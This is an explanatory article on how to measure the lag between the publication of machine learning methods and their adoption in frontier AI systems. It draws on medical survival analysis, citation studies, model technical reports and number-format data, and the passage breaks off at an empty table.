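# Measuring how quickly published machine learning methods reach frontier AI systems

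## What an adoption lag is and how to calculate one

An adoption lag is the time between the first public description of a machine learning method and its first use in a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The description must be detailed enough for another team to try the method. Adoption means using the method to build or run a frontier system, so a company that only cites the paper, or tries the method on a small model and drops it, has not adopted it.

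Forecasters of AI progress care about the lag because it bears on how much of last year's research is already inside this year's models. Safety researchers have a more practical reason. Research that aims to make AI systems safer sometimes makes them more capable as well, and a researcher with such a result has to decide whether to publish it. If AI companies typically take up published methods within weeks, publication could speed up capabilities almost at once. If they take three years, or never do it, the speed-up comes later or not at all. (Its size also depends on how soon the companies would have found the method without the publication, known as the rediscovery time.)

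Few researchers have measured the lag for AI directly, so the tools for measuring it come mostly from medicine and industrial economics, where people have worked on the problem for decades. Research in medicine also shows that estimates of the return on research can depend heavily on the lag, even when the lag is poorly known. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) describes an estimate that British research on heart disease returned 9% a year through better health, assuming a 17-year lag between research and benefit. The estimated return rose to 13% with a lag of 10 years and fell to 6% with a lag of 25 years.

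### Where methods enter a frontier system

Developers build a frontier system in stages, and a new method can enter at any of them. The first stage, and usually the largest, is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) reports that the largest language models with publicly documented training learn from tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills through examples, human preferences or reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets a score. Developers can also change how a finished model works in use, by rewriting its instructions, giving it tools such as a web browser, or splitting a job among many copies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand.

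The stage at which a method is used should affect its lag. A team can try a new prompting technique the day it reads about it, but a new pretraining method has to wait for the next large training run, where mistakes are expensive.

A single method can also enter different stages at different times. Muon is an optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's weights in response to its errors during training. Most developers had used an older optimizer called AdamW. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes pretraining with AdamW and then switching to a variant of Muon in "mid-training", a stage that some developers place between pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning. The team switched because AdamW became less efficient in early experiments as the batches of training data grew. Others had reported that changing optimizers partway could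 harm a model, but the team saw no sudden jumps in error.

A dataset with one column for "uses Muon" would record a yes for this model, even though its pretraining run didn't use Muon. The evidence for Muon also differs by stage. Muon's inventors left open whether its benefits would carry over to reinforcement learning, and *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) calls the later evidence on post-training mixed. It makes more sense to calculate separate lags for pretraining and post-training than a single one.

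### The dates in a method's life

Several dates could serve as the start or the end of the lag. The table lists all of them for a hypothetical method, in months from the preprint (the version of a paper that researchers post online before a journal or conference accepts it).

| Event | Months from preprint | Usual source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery inside a team | −5 | Authors' later recollections, if any |
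| Preprint | 0 | Date stamp on the paper |
| Replication by an outside team | 3 | A second paper, or released code |
| First use in training a frontier system | 7 | Seldom public |
| Release of that system | 12 | Company announcement |
| Disclosure that the system uses the method | 14 | Technical report |
| Use in most new systems | 36 | A count across many models |

The adoption lag here is seven months. The majority lag, the time from first public description until most new systems use the method, is 36 months. Choosing a different start or end date changes these figures. An outsider would probably not know when training began and would have to use the release date, which gives 12 months because it includes five months of training and testing. Someone who mistook the date of disclosure for the date of use would get 14 months. A historian of ideas might count from the discovery, which gives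 12 months to first use and 41 to majority use.

The start date can also be hard to fix. The optimizer in *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) was first described in code and a blog post. In 2025 another group published a test at the scale of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in which Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the computation. That same year, the developers of Kimi, a Chinese model, used Muon for pretraining at the trillion-parameter scale. Someone who requires a formal paper and counts from the billion-parameter test will find a shorter lag than someone who counts from the blog post, even though the engineers in a position to adopt Muon could already read the blog post.

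A lag can also be negative. If a company discovered the hypothetical method independently and used it in a training run three months before the preprint appeared, its lag would be minus three months. Negative lags are hard to observe because a company that keeps a method secret has little reason to announce later that it was first. Researchers who start from published papers and look only for later uses will miss them.

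Inconsistent choices of start and end dates have confused research on medical time lags for years. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on time lags and found that three of them reported a lag of 17 years but measured different things. One measured from original research to use in practice, another measured from a drug's discovery to its sale, and the third traced back through four generations of citations behind advances in the care of newborn babies. Only one study in the review had use in practice as its end point. A later paper, *How long does biomedical research take?*, repeats the criticism and adds that few people have looked at where in the process the delay occurs.

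Another problem is that one of the three estimates was a sum of average durations from separate studies of separate stages, and one of those durations was really a range of 6 to 13 years. When Morris and colleagues allowed for that range, the estimate changed from 17 years to between 17 and 23. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. Adding the usual time from preprint to replication for one set of methods to the usual time from training to release for another might give a total that doesn't describe any actual method.

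### Methods that nobody has adopted yet

When a study ends, some methods will not have reached a frontier system. Their adoption lags are still unknown, because some will be adopted later and others never will. This is called censoring, and ignoring it makes adoption look faster than it is.

Suppose a researcher follows ten methods for 36 months after publication. Frontier developers adopt five of them, at 2, 4, 8, 14 and 30 months, and do not adopt the other five during that time. The median lag among the adopted methods is 8 months, but this describes only methods that were adopted within three years. A researcher about to publish does not know whether anyone will adopt their method, so they need an estimate that includes all ten.

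Medical statisticians use a survival curve for this. In a cancer study, the curve shows the share of patients still alive, or still free of relapse, at each moment after diagnosis or treatment. Here it shows the share of methods that nobody has adopted yet, starting at 100% and dropping with each adoption.

| Month | Unadopted just before | Adopted that month | Share still unadopted |
|---|---|---|---|
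| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 14 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 30 | 6 | 1 | 50% |

The median is 30 months, when the curve reaches 50%. With one fewer adoption, the curve would have stopped at 60%, and the researcher could say only that the median was longer than 36 months.

In this example every method has a full three years of follow-up, so simple counting is enough. Real methods appear at different times, and a study that ends today has watched last spring's papers for only a few months. The Kaplan–Meier estimate deals with this, and Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain it for cancer researchers. At each adoption date the share still unadopted is multiplied by the fraction of methods under observation that got through that date without adoption:

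S(new) = S(old) × (1 − d / n)

Here d is the number of adoptions on that date and n is the number of methods still unadopted and under observation just before it. Suppose that one of the five unadopted methods came out 10 months before the study ended. It counts in n at months 2, 4 and 8 and then drops out. At month 14, n is 6 instead of 7, so the share falls from 70% to 70% × 5/6, or about 58%. At month 30 it falls to 58% × 4/5, or about 47%. The estimate uses the fact that this method went 10 months without adoption, but assumes nothing about what happens to it afterward.

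Adoption dates can also be uncertain for other reasons. If a company's first detailed technical report shows a method already in use, the company adopted it at some unknown earlier time, which statisticians call left censoring. If last year's report from the same company describes a training recipe without the method and this year's includes it, the adoption date lies between the two training runs. Statistical methods exist that can use the partial information in both cases.

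Secrecy is harder to handle. Standard survival methods work only if the cases that drop out of view are as likely to have the event later as the cases that remain, as Clark and colleagues stress. In medicine, this assumption fails, for example, when patients leave a trial because the drug is making them ill. In AI, it may fail because companies stop describing their training, and they have most reason to hide the methods that work best. Suppose that developers had quietly adopted two of the five "unadopted" methods at month 6. The true curve would reach 50% at month 8, so the estimate of 30 months would be almost four times the true figure. Methods replaced by a better technique cause the opposite error. They are unlikely to be adopted afterwards, so an analyst who treats them like any other method that has dropped out of view will expect too many late adoptions.

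Much of the data needed to calculate adoption lags is missing. *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, could identify the number format used in training for 272 of 837 notable models. Many prominent recent models were among those missing. Early adopters of a new format tended to be among the models trained with the most computing power, so the gaps probably include many of the models most likely to have adopted early. Even a document that discusses training can be too general to help. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material, which doesn't show when the developer adopted any particular technique for preparing data.

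### Which methods and whose use to count

Many methods are well known because frontier systems use them. A study that lists well-known methods and looks up when frontier systems began to use each one therefore leaves out the methods that frontier systems never adopted, and almost every method on its list has a lag.

Medical researchers have instead started from published papers and tracked which findings reached clinical use. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study of 101 papers that appeared in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983, each promising a major clinical use. By 2003, 27 of the technologies had reached a published randomised trial. Five were in licensed use when Ioannidis wrote, and one was in wide use. A study that started from treatments in wide use and worked backwards would have found only one of the 101.

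The share of methods that developers adopt and the time adoption takes are therefore separate quantities, and a study should report both. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* gives both for medicine. About a quarter of promising basic papers led to a clinical trial within 20 years, and when a discovery did lead to highly cited research in humans, the median delay was 24 years.

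Choosing methods by fame clearly inflates the share adopted, but its effect on the lag is less obvious. The 24-year figure comes from work that traced famous results back to their origins, which can reveal long delays. AI methods are so young that they can only show shorter lags. A method that first appeared in December 2024 and was famous by December 2026 for its use in frontier systems had a lag of at most two years. Methods from the same month that take longer to be adopted are missing from the list, so a list of recent successes makes adoption look fast.

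Self-adoption, the use of a method by the organisation that invented it, should also be measured separately. The inventors have the working code, know which settings failed, and may have designed the method for their employer's next model, so they do not need to wait for the paper. In the medical study that Ioannidis describes, having an author from industry was associated with a tenfold increase in translation to human experiments. That could mean that companies push their own discoveries harder, or that they put their names only on discoveries they already intended to pursue. Self-adoption still counts as adoption for a forecaster, but it is nearly irrelevant to a safety researcher deciding whether to publish, since the organisation would have had the method anyway. Averaging a lag of zero at the inventor's own company with a lag of 18 months at its competitors gives nine months, which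 hides the difference between them.

The spread of a method is also easily confused with the spread of a capability. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model in its cybersecurity index (one whose trained weights anyone can download) matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This is a gap in capability, and the open model's developers may have closed it with published methods, methods they found themselves, or more computing power and better data. Research on how long other developers took to build models comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 measures the same kind of gap. Two companies can reach the same test score with different techniques, and a method can spread to every company without changing their ranking.

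### From first use to majority use

Economists have studied the later part of the process, from the first user to most users, since the 1950s. The classic work is a 1961 study by the American economist Edwin Mansfield, who followed 12 innovations in the coal, steel, railway and brewing industries. Metcalfe writes in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* that Mansfield found it took 5 to 10 years on average for half the firms in an industry to begin using an important innovation, with wide variation. Mansfield later recalled in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that it generally took more than 10 years for all the major firms to do so.

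The share of firms using an innovation tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. In Mansfield's model, the proportion of remaining firms that adopt in a given period rises with the share that have already adopted. If p is that share and b is a constant for the innovation, then p grows at the rate b × p × (1 − p). Growth is fastest when half the firms have adopted, at nearly three times the rate at 10% or 90%. Profitability and the size of the investment explained about nine tenths of the variation in b from one innovation to another.

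An S-shaped curve can have different causes. Firms may learn about an innovation from one another, or they may all know about it but differ in how much they stand to gain, so that more adopt it as the price falls. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) shows that either process produces an S-shaped curve, so an analyst cannot tell from the curve alone whether publication was the constraint on adoption. The exact formula for the curve is also an assumption, and *The Diffusion of Innovations* (Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki) argues that forcing data into Mansfield's formula can badly bias estimates of speed. With a handful of frontier developers and few major releases a year, one S-shaped formula would be hard to distinguish from another anyway.

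The innovations Mansfield studied were mostly plant and equipment. A firm that had bought a new steel mill seldom went back, and Hall notes that people rarely abandon a technology once they have paid for it. She makes an exception for practices, which cost less to adopt and are easier to drop. Many machine learning methods look more like practices. Apte proposes a change to Muon that needs only a few lines of code, although a developer would still want to pay for trial runs before risking a large model on it. A method this easy to adopt is also easy to replace, so it may enter a frontier system within months and be replaced by something better before most systems use it, which would give it a short adoption lag and no majority lag.

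Other methods do depend on hardware. The number formats that Epoch AI tracked set how many bits a computer uses for each number during training, and developers cannot benefit from a new format until they have chips that support it. Two such formats, FP16 and BF16, gained their first users within two years, reached half of the models with known formats around year three and became the default within five. The sample includes notable models outside the frontier, so three years only approximates the majority lag for frontier systems. Because these formats had to wait for hardware, there is also no strong reason to expect the same lag for a prompting technique or a new optimizer.

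## Evidence from citations

Companies seldom announce when they first used a method, but they do publish papers and patents that cite earlier work. Since the 1990s, economists have used the time between the dates of the cited and citing documents to estimate how quickly knowledge spreads between organisations. The same calculation is possible for AI.

### From citation dates to a lag

A researcher first chooses which organisations to study and collects their papers or patents. The age of each cited work is the year of the citing document minus the year of the cited one. Suppose a company's 2026 paper cites seven works, from 2025, 2024, 2024, 2023, 2022, 2017 and 2014. Their ages are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 9 and 12 years. The most common age (the mode) is two years, the median is three and the mean is 4.7. Authors keep citing a few classics for decades, which raises the mean, so the choice of average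 can double the result.

The result also depends on how many papers were published each year. If a field produced 50 papers four years ago and 100 papers two years ago, and a company cites ten from each year, the raw counts are equal even though the company cited a fifth of the older papers and only a tenth of the newer ones. AI research has grown very quickly, so raw counts will tend to make uptake look faster than it is.

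*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) corrected for this across American science as a whole. It used 2.4 million papers from 110 leading US universities and about 230,000 from the 200 leading US R&D companies, all from 1981 to 1999. The companies cited the university papers about a million times and one another's papers 640,000 times.

The team sorted the papers into groups by field and year, such as company chemistry papers from 1995 and university chemistry papers from 1991. For each pair of groups they divided the number of citations by the number of citations that could have occurred:

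p = c / (n₁ × n₂)

Here c is the number of citations, n₁ the number of papers that could have cited and n₂ the number they could have cited. With 100 company papers, 1,000 university papers and 20 citations, p is 20/100,000, or 0.02%. They then fitted a curve to these probabilities:

p(L) = α × exp(−β₁L) × (1 − exp(−β₂L))

L is the lag in years, and α adjusts the height of the curve for the fields and years involved. Over time, the middle factor falls as the paper goes out of date, and the last factor rises as more researchers hear of it. In these data β₂ is tiny, so the last factor is almost equal to β₂L and the curve peaks at L = 1/β₁. When universities cited other universities' chemistry papers, β₁ was 0.351, so the peak came 2.85 years after publication.

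### Lags between universities and companies

The table gives the average peak across six large fields for papers, and across technology classes for patents.

| Citing documents | Cited documents | Most common lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| University papers | Other universities' papers | 3.06 |
| Company papers | University papers | 3.02 |
| Company papers | Other companies' papers | 3.30 |
| Company papers | The same company's papers | 1.70 |
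| Company patents | Other companies' patents | 4.78 |
| Company patents | The same company's patents | 2.97 |

Companies cited university research as quickly as other universities did. They cited their own papers almost twice as quickly as those of other companies, which is another reason to measure self-adoption separately. Researchers can learn about a colleague's result before a journal publishes it. Adams and colleagues estimated that an extra year of publication delay in a field added about a year to the time companies took to cite university papers. Companies that did more research of their own cited newer work.

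Computer science was the slowest of the six fields, with a lag of 4.25 years between universities, compared with 1.75 years for physics. The paper links this partly to long review times at computer science journals.

The patent figure is harder to interpret. The 4.78 years run from grant to grant, so they include the time the citing patent took to get from application to grant, which is typically about two years. Adams and colleagues cite an earlier study of energy patents that dated the citing patent from its application and found a lag of only 2.8 years. Patent examiners and lawyers also choose many of the citations, so the inventors may never have read the cited work.

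The three-year figure for papers comes partly from the fitted formula, because citations in the raw data peaked earlier, in the second year. The figure also depends on the measure used. For a curve of this shape, the median is about 1.7 times the mode and the mean about twice the mode, so a mode of three years implies a median of about five years and a mean of about six.

More importantly, none of these averages measures the time to first use. The citation curve starts to rise as soon as a paper appears, and its peak shows when citing is most common. A company that adopted a method after two months would be one early point on a curve that peaks at three years. If anything, the peak is closer to a majority lag, but it doesn't measure that either, because a paper can pass its citation peak without most organisations ever using its method.

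Even a company's citation of a university paper may be an early step toward using its ideas. Adams and colleagues mention a separate study of patents that cited papers from California's research universities, in which the most common lag was 8.33 years. They note that this is close to the sum of their own figures, three years for science to reach company researchers and 4.8 years for it to pass between inventions. Adding averages from different studies is risky, as the medical literature shows, but the comparison suggests that several years can separate a company's first citation of an idea from its use in a product.

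### Citation ages in AI research

The journal delays of the 1980s and 1990s have mostly disappeared from AI. Researchers at the main conferences now usually post a preprint and code while the paper is under review. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) puts the time for a result to become visible worldwide at 24 hours. It also reports that the time papers took to collect 25 citations fell from about 1,000 days to about 800 in research on the web and information retrieval. This measure includes only papers that reached 25 citations, so it has the same flaw as a median lag that leaves out unadopted methods.

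*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) is closer to an AI version of the Adams study. It compares about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences by whether they had company funding, other funding or none. The work they cited was most often two years old. Among papers published from 2018 to 2022, the mean age of cited work was 4.79 years with company funding, 4.92 with other funding and 5.03 with none.

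Industry-funded researchers cite newer work than unfunded researchers, but only by about three months. The two-year peak is shorter than the 4.25 years that Adams and colleagues found for computer science. Some of that gap is probably real, given the spread of preprints. Some of it must come from the method, since Gnewuch and Ruas used shares of citations without dividing by the number of papers available to cite.

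Their measure is also too coarse for lags of weeks or months. They subtracted calendar years, so a citation with an age of one year could have come a few days after the cited paper or almost two years after it. Also, a company-funded paper may come from a university group that has a grant but doesn't work closely with anyone who trains a frontier system.

### Whether a citation means use

Researchers may cite a paper because they used its method, but they may also want to criticise it, compare it with their own, or show that they know the field. Two recent studies of AI models measure how much this matters. Both concern scientists who use models in their research rather than developers who build methods into frontier systems, but the problem of telling use from mention is the same.

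Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science*, studied foundation models, meaning large pretrained models that other people can adapt to many tasks. Earlier estimates of AI use in science had ranged from 0.75% of publications by 2025 to 5.3% by 2021, depending on the indicator. The team, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found 268,694 papers that cited at least one foundation model. They extracted the three-sentence passage around each citation, about 736,000 passages in all, and had a language model sort them into three groups:

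- background mentions of the foundation model
- use of the model as it was
- use of the model after further training on the scientists' own data.

A paper counted as an adopter if at least one passage showed either form of use. Over the previous five years, citation counts overstated real use by 141%, so counting citations would have given 241 adopters for every 100 papers that used a foundation model.

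By the team's hand-checked estimates, the language model that sorted the citations mistook 4.6% of background mentions for some form of use. One mistake is enough to count a paper wrongly as an adopter, and if the mistakes are independent, a paper with ten background mentions has a 38% chance of at least one. The researchers estimated how often this happened for papers with different numbers of citations and adjusted their totals. Without the adjustment, they would have overstated adoption by 15% and further training of models by 86%.

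The team made no similar correction for missed uses. A paper might cite a model only in its introduction and then use it without a citation, which the method would count as a mention. The team argues that this matters less, because the average adopting paper had three passages that showed use, and the classifier would have to miss all of them to miss the adoption. Still, the true overstatement could be somewhat below 141%.

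*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) later applied a similar method to 62 large language models. It counted 22,504 of the 108,514 papers that cited them, or about 21%, as adopters. An adopter had to use the model to produce a scientific result, for example by classifying documents, and help with writing did not count. The earlier study's 141% implies that about 41% of citing papers were adopters, so on either figure most papers that cited a model had not used it. The two studies covered different models, and most of the use in the earlier one was of vision models. The later study's classifier also found only 57.6% of the passages that showed use in a hand-labelled sample, so 21% is probably too low.

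Trišović also tracked how use changed after each model's release. Models from 2019 reached their peak use in science after about four years, and models from 2023 after about a year and a half. The data stop at the end of 2025, however, when no 2023 model was old enough to show a four-year peak, and the estimates of peak time leave out models whose use was still rising. Both choices favour early peaks among recent models. Trišović reports that the trend survives when the analysis requires a minimum model age, which makes it unlikely that censoring explains all of it. (The age of the models that academics test is a lag in the opposite direction, from frontier systems back to research, and Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, found that the newest model tested in comparative studies published in 2026 had a median age of 531 days.)

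When estimating a lag, the timing of background mentions matters more than their number. If they made up the same share of citations at every age of the cited paper, removing them would not move the peak. But their share probably varies, because an author can mention a method the week it appears, before anyone has had time to try it on a large model, and can keep mentioning it long after better methods have replaced it. Early mentions would make the estimated lag too short, and late ones would make it too long.

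Counting documents closer to practical use can give very different delays depending on the type of document. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, tracked 1,747 papers on subjects such as fairness, privacy and explainability into patents and code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They used the Kaplan–Meier method to account for papers that had not yet reached a patent or repository. On average, the papers took more than eight years to reach a patent and one year to reach a code repository.

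The same research therefore appears slow or fast depending on which documents count as adoption. Neither figure is a good estimate of time to use. The papers date from 2015 to 2022 and only about 6% had reached a patent, so "more than eight years" is best read as a minimum. The figure for code measures the time until a GitHub user first bookmarked or copied the repository, which may show only interest.

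### Crediting the methods inside language models

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, looked for published methods in the models themselves. Their results cover only models documented before June 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest, but few others have tried to link specific published methods to a defined set of leading models.

The researchers began with a survey article on large language models and listed the innovations it described. These included the transformer (the neural network design behind most large language models), training with lower-precision numbers, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. They looked for the earliest publication of each innovation, including preprints, by searching the references of the survey and of the papers on the ten largest publicly documented language models, ranked by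 training computation. They credited each innovation to the companies where that publication's authors worked. Then they read the model papers and recorded which innovations each model used.

Companies originated or co-originated 26 of the innovations on the final list. Google, counted separately from its sister company DeepMind, originated 14 of them, OpenAI five and Meta three. If each use of an innovation in a model counts as one adoption, Google's innovations were adopted 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. None of the ten models came from OpenAI, so all 19 adoptions of its innovations were by other organisations. Google's total includes uses in its own model PaLM, and Meta's includes uses in its models LLaMA and OPT.

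Judging by these adoption totals, a company's total citations were a poor guide to how much the largest models used its research. Microsoft was second only to Google in total citations from 2010 to 2023, but it is not listed as an originator of any of the innovations. OpenAI ranked 15th of 23 companies by total citations but second by adoptions. It had published few papers, but its average number of citations per paper was among the highest, so that measure reflected its adoptions better.

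On average, an innovation from Google, OpenAI or Meta appeared in about four of the ten models. This is low for a list that includes only methods adopted at least once. One reason is that several of the methods were alternatives to each other. For instance, the list has four ways of representing word order in a transformer, and it is unlikely that all four would have appeared in most of the models.

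Cottier and colleagues ask readers to treat these results with particular caution. They often found it hard to tell who had introduced a method first. For example, the survey gave one origin for pre-normalisation, a change to the transformer that makes training more stable, but the paper on the Megatron-LM model pointed to OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT. The team followed the survey. Choosing GPT-2 would have credited OpenAI and changed the start date for calculating a lag. They left out weight decay, a standard way to keep a model's weights small, because its origins might go back to statistical work in the 1940s. They also left out restarting training from a saved copy after a sudden rise in errors, because they suspected that many developers did this without reporting it.

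The study does not report lags, but a reader could calculate them by subtracting each innovation's date from the date of the first listed model that used it. The result would cover only successful methods. It would also include cases such as the Chinchilla scaling laws, a formula for balancing model size against training data. DeepMind published the formula and the Chinchilla model in the same paper, so DeepMind's own lag was zero.

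### The missing papers from frontier developers

Every method in this section depends on the adopting organisation publishing something. Cottier and colleagues had to exclude GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 because their developers had released too little about how they built them. These were among the most capable models of the time, so the remaining ten were the largest documented models rather than the frontier.

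Disclosure has since declined further. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on an index of developers' transparency. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of papers with industry funding at the conferences they studied fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and they suggest that companies were moving to preprints and their own websites. Citation databases can cover such material badly. Cottier and colleagues found 81 works of OpenAI's research in the database OpenAlex and had to add another 82 by hand. For the papers they could match, another database recorded 4.2 times as many citations to OpenAI's work as OpenAlex did, compared with an average of 1.9 times across companies.

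Better databases would fix only part of this problem. A company's published papers may come from a research group whose work never enters its main models, while the engineers who train those models publish nothing. The company's citations would then not show what those engineers read.

Adams and colleagues considered whether secrecy might have distorted their results. They argued that papers companies had held back for strategic reasons would have cited older work by the time they came out. Companies cited one another only about three months more slowly than universities did, so the delays looked small. They acknowledge that this argument fails if companies block some papers permanently, because those papers have no citation dates.

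Frontier AI developers may never disclose that they use a method, which is a more likely problem than late disclosure. Suppose that a closed developer starts using a method two months after publication and never mentions it, and that an open developer adopts the method after 20 months and cites the original paper. A citation study would record a lag of 20 months. The study could also understate the lag, if closed developers were slower than open ones or never adopted the method. Citation data cannot distinguish these cases, so a lag estimated from citations today mostly describes universities and the developers that still publish their methods.

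## Evidence from technical reports, model cards and released code

The documents that developers publish about their own models are better evidence of use than citations, because many of them name the methods that went into the model. A company may cite a method it has never used.

### What each document records

The most detailed document is usually the technical report, a paper in which a developer describes a model's design and training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports the use of the optimizer Muon and lists the parts of the model that DeepSeek still trained with the older AdamW. It also cites the papers behind most of its design choices, so an outsider can look up when those papers were published. But the report leaves out some small details of the attention design and refers readers to the released code for them.

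A model card is a shorter summary for people who want to use the model. DeepSeek's card for V4 names Muon and the main changes to the architecture. The chip company NVIDIA also offers the model, and its card *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) gives the release date as 23 April 2026. Another NVIDIA card mentions Muon but lists the collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". Some cards give training dates, which are more useful than release dates for calculating a lag. Meta's card for Llama 2, for example, gives a training period of January to July 2023.

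A developer that releases a model's weights also has to release enough information to run them, including a configuration file that lists settings such as the number of layers and the size of each part. Some methods are visible in these settings even if the developer never mentions them. One is grouped-query attention. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. It runs in many parallel "heads", each of which normally stores its own keys and values (data about the earlier tokens). In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. If the file lists 64 heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, the model uses this method.

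An unofficial guide, also called *DeepSeek V4* (2026), used the configuration file to show how DeepSeek's largest model had grown. The model has 61 layers and 128 attention heads, the same as V3. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. V4 has 384 experts per layer, up from 256, and each is 50% wider. Each V4 expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072 parameters, so 384 experts in each of 61 layers have about 1.55 trillion parameters, nearly all of the model's 1.6 trillion. These settings would be hard for a developer to misreport, because the model would not run with the wrong ones.

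The file describes only the finished model, not the optimizer or data used to train it. The stored number format may also differ from the one used in pretraining. The expert weights in DeepSeek-V4 use a 4-bit format, but DeepSeek introduced that format in post-training, so the file could lead someone to conclude wrongly that DeepSeek had adopted 4-bit pretraining.

Complete training code and data would resolve most of these questions, but developers rarely release them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data description that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Developers also update their code after a release, so the current version may contain methods that the original training run did not use.

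### Epoch AI's count of number formats

Epoch AI's study of number formats shows how to collect this kind of evidence from hundreds of models. The researchers started with 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025 and gathered links to their technical reports and code. A script searched these sources for terms such as "fp16" and "mixed_precision" and kept the 3,000 characters on either side of each match. GPT-4.1 extracted evidence about the training format from these passages, then combined the evidence for each model and chose a label. When a report and the code disagreed, the script gave priority to the report.

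Of the 272 models with an identifiable format, 112 were open source. To check the labels, the researchers worked out the format by hand for 194 rows and found 8 errors, or about 4%. The errors typically involved indirect evidence, such as which chips were available at the time or what a software library does by default. The researchers also repeated the analysis on a larger set of more than 1,500 models, 570 of which had an identifiable format, and saw very similar trends.

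The 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 took about three years to reach half of the models, which is one of the few published estimates of a majority lag in AI. Epoch AI predicted that if the 8-bit format FP8 followed the same pattern, it could be standard by around 2028. Epoch AI thought 4-bit training might come next, but noted that it was still difficult to keep training stable with so few bits.

The 4% error rate matters much less than the missing data. The study has no training format for 565 of the 837 models, about two thirds. Suppose the format was unknown for about two thirds of the models released in some year, and half of the rest used a new format. The new format's true share could be anywhere from about 16%, if none of the unidentified models used it, to about 84%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing models probably include many early adopters, so frontier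 systems probably reached 50% earlier than the chart suggests. The larger set of models does not solve this problem, because developers that kept their training formats secret are missing from both sets.

### FP8 and 4-bit training since the forecast

A 16-bit format can represent at most 65,536 different values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format 16. Calculations with fewer bits are faster and use less memory, but they introduce more rounding error. Developers can divide the numbers into small blocks and give each block its own scaling factor to reduce this error.

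DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was a prominent early example of FP8 training on a very large model. According to *Low precision training*, NVIDIA's Hopper chips, in use at the time, were supposed to run FP8 calculations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but the gain in real training was much smaller. DeepSeek's recipe sped up training the least of those compared on Hopper, because the chips had no built-in support for its fine-grained scaling factors and had to apply them in software. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, has built-in support for a version of FP8 with a scaling factor for every 32 values.

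Better hardware removes one obstacle to FP8 becoming standard by 2028, as Epoch AI forecasts. Companies outside the frontier, such as the translation company DeepL, have also described training language models in FP8. But Epoch AI last updated its count in May 2025, so it is unclear whether adoption is on course to match the forecast.

Training in 4 bits has worked in large experiments. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA researchers used the company's 4-bit format, NVFP4, to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. Throughout the run, its prediction error stayed close to that of the same model trained in FP8, and switching to a 16-bit format near the end narrowed the remaining gap. *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* describes a further NVIDIA comparison on two 8-billion-parameter models. NVIDIA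 sells the chips that benefit from this format, so it has an interest in the result. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (October 2026) compared different 4-bit recipes on medium-sized models and left open whether its conclusions would apply to larger production runs.

DeepSeek used 4-bit expert weights in V4's post-training to reduce memory use and computation. According to its report, existing chips have the same peak speed when multiplying 4-bit numbers by 8-bit numbers as when multiplying two 8-bit numbers, though future chips could in theory be a third more efficient. Part of the method's benefit therefore depends on hardware that DeepSeek did not yet have.

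### Lags calculated from Barnett's catalogue

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining methods used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3 used 24 of them, DeepSeek-V3 used 17, and five were common to both. Barnett read the reports on these models and three predecessors, and included both methods the developers had implemented and published ideas they said had inspired a change.

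To find out whether limits on computing power would slow research on algorithms, Barnett estimated how much computation each method's inventors had used in their published experiments. Excluding methods that needed almost none, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Even so, about half of the 36 methods could have been developed with no more computation than was used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

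The catalogue gives a publication date for every method, but Barnett did not calculate lags. Subtracting these dates from the models' release dates gives the lags below. The dates for Muon and for the models in the last column come from their developers' publications.

| Method | First description | Model | Months to release | Earlier model (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
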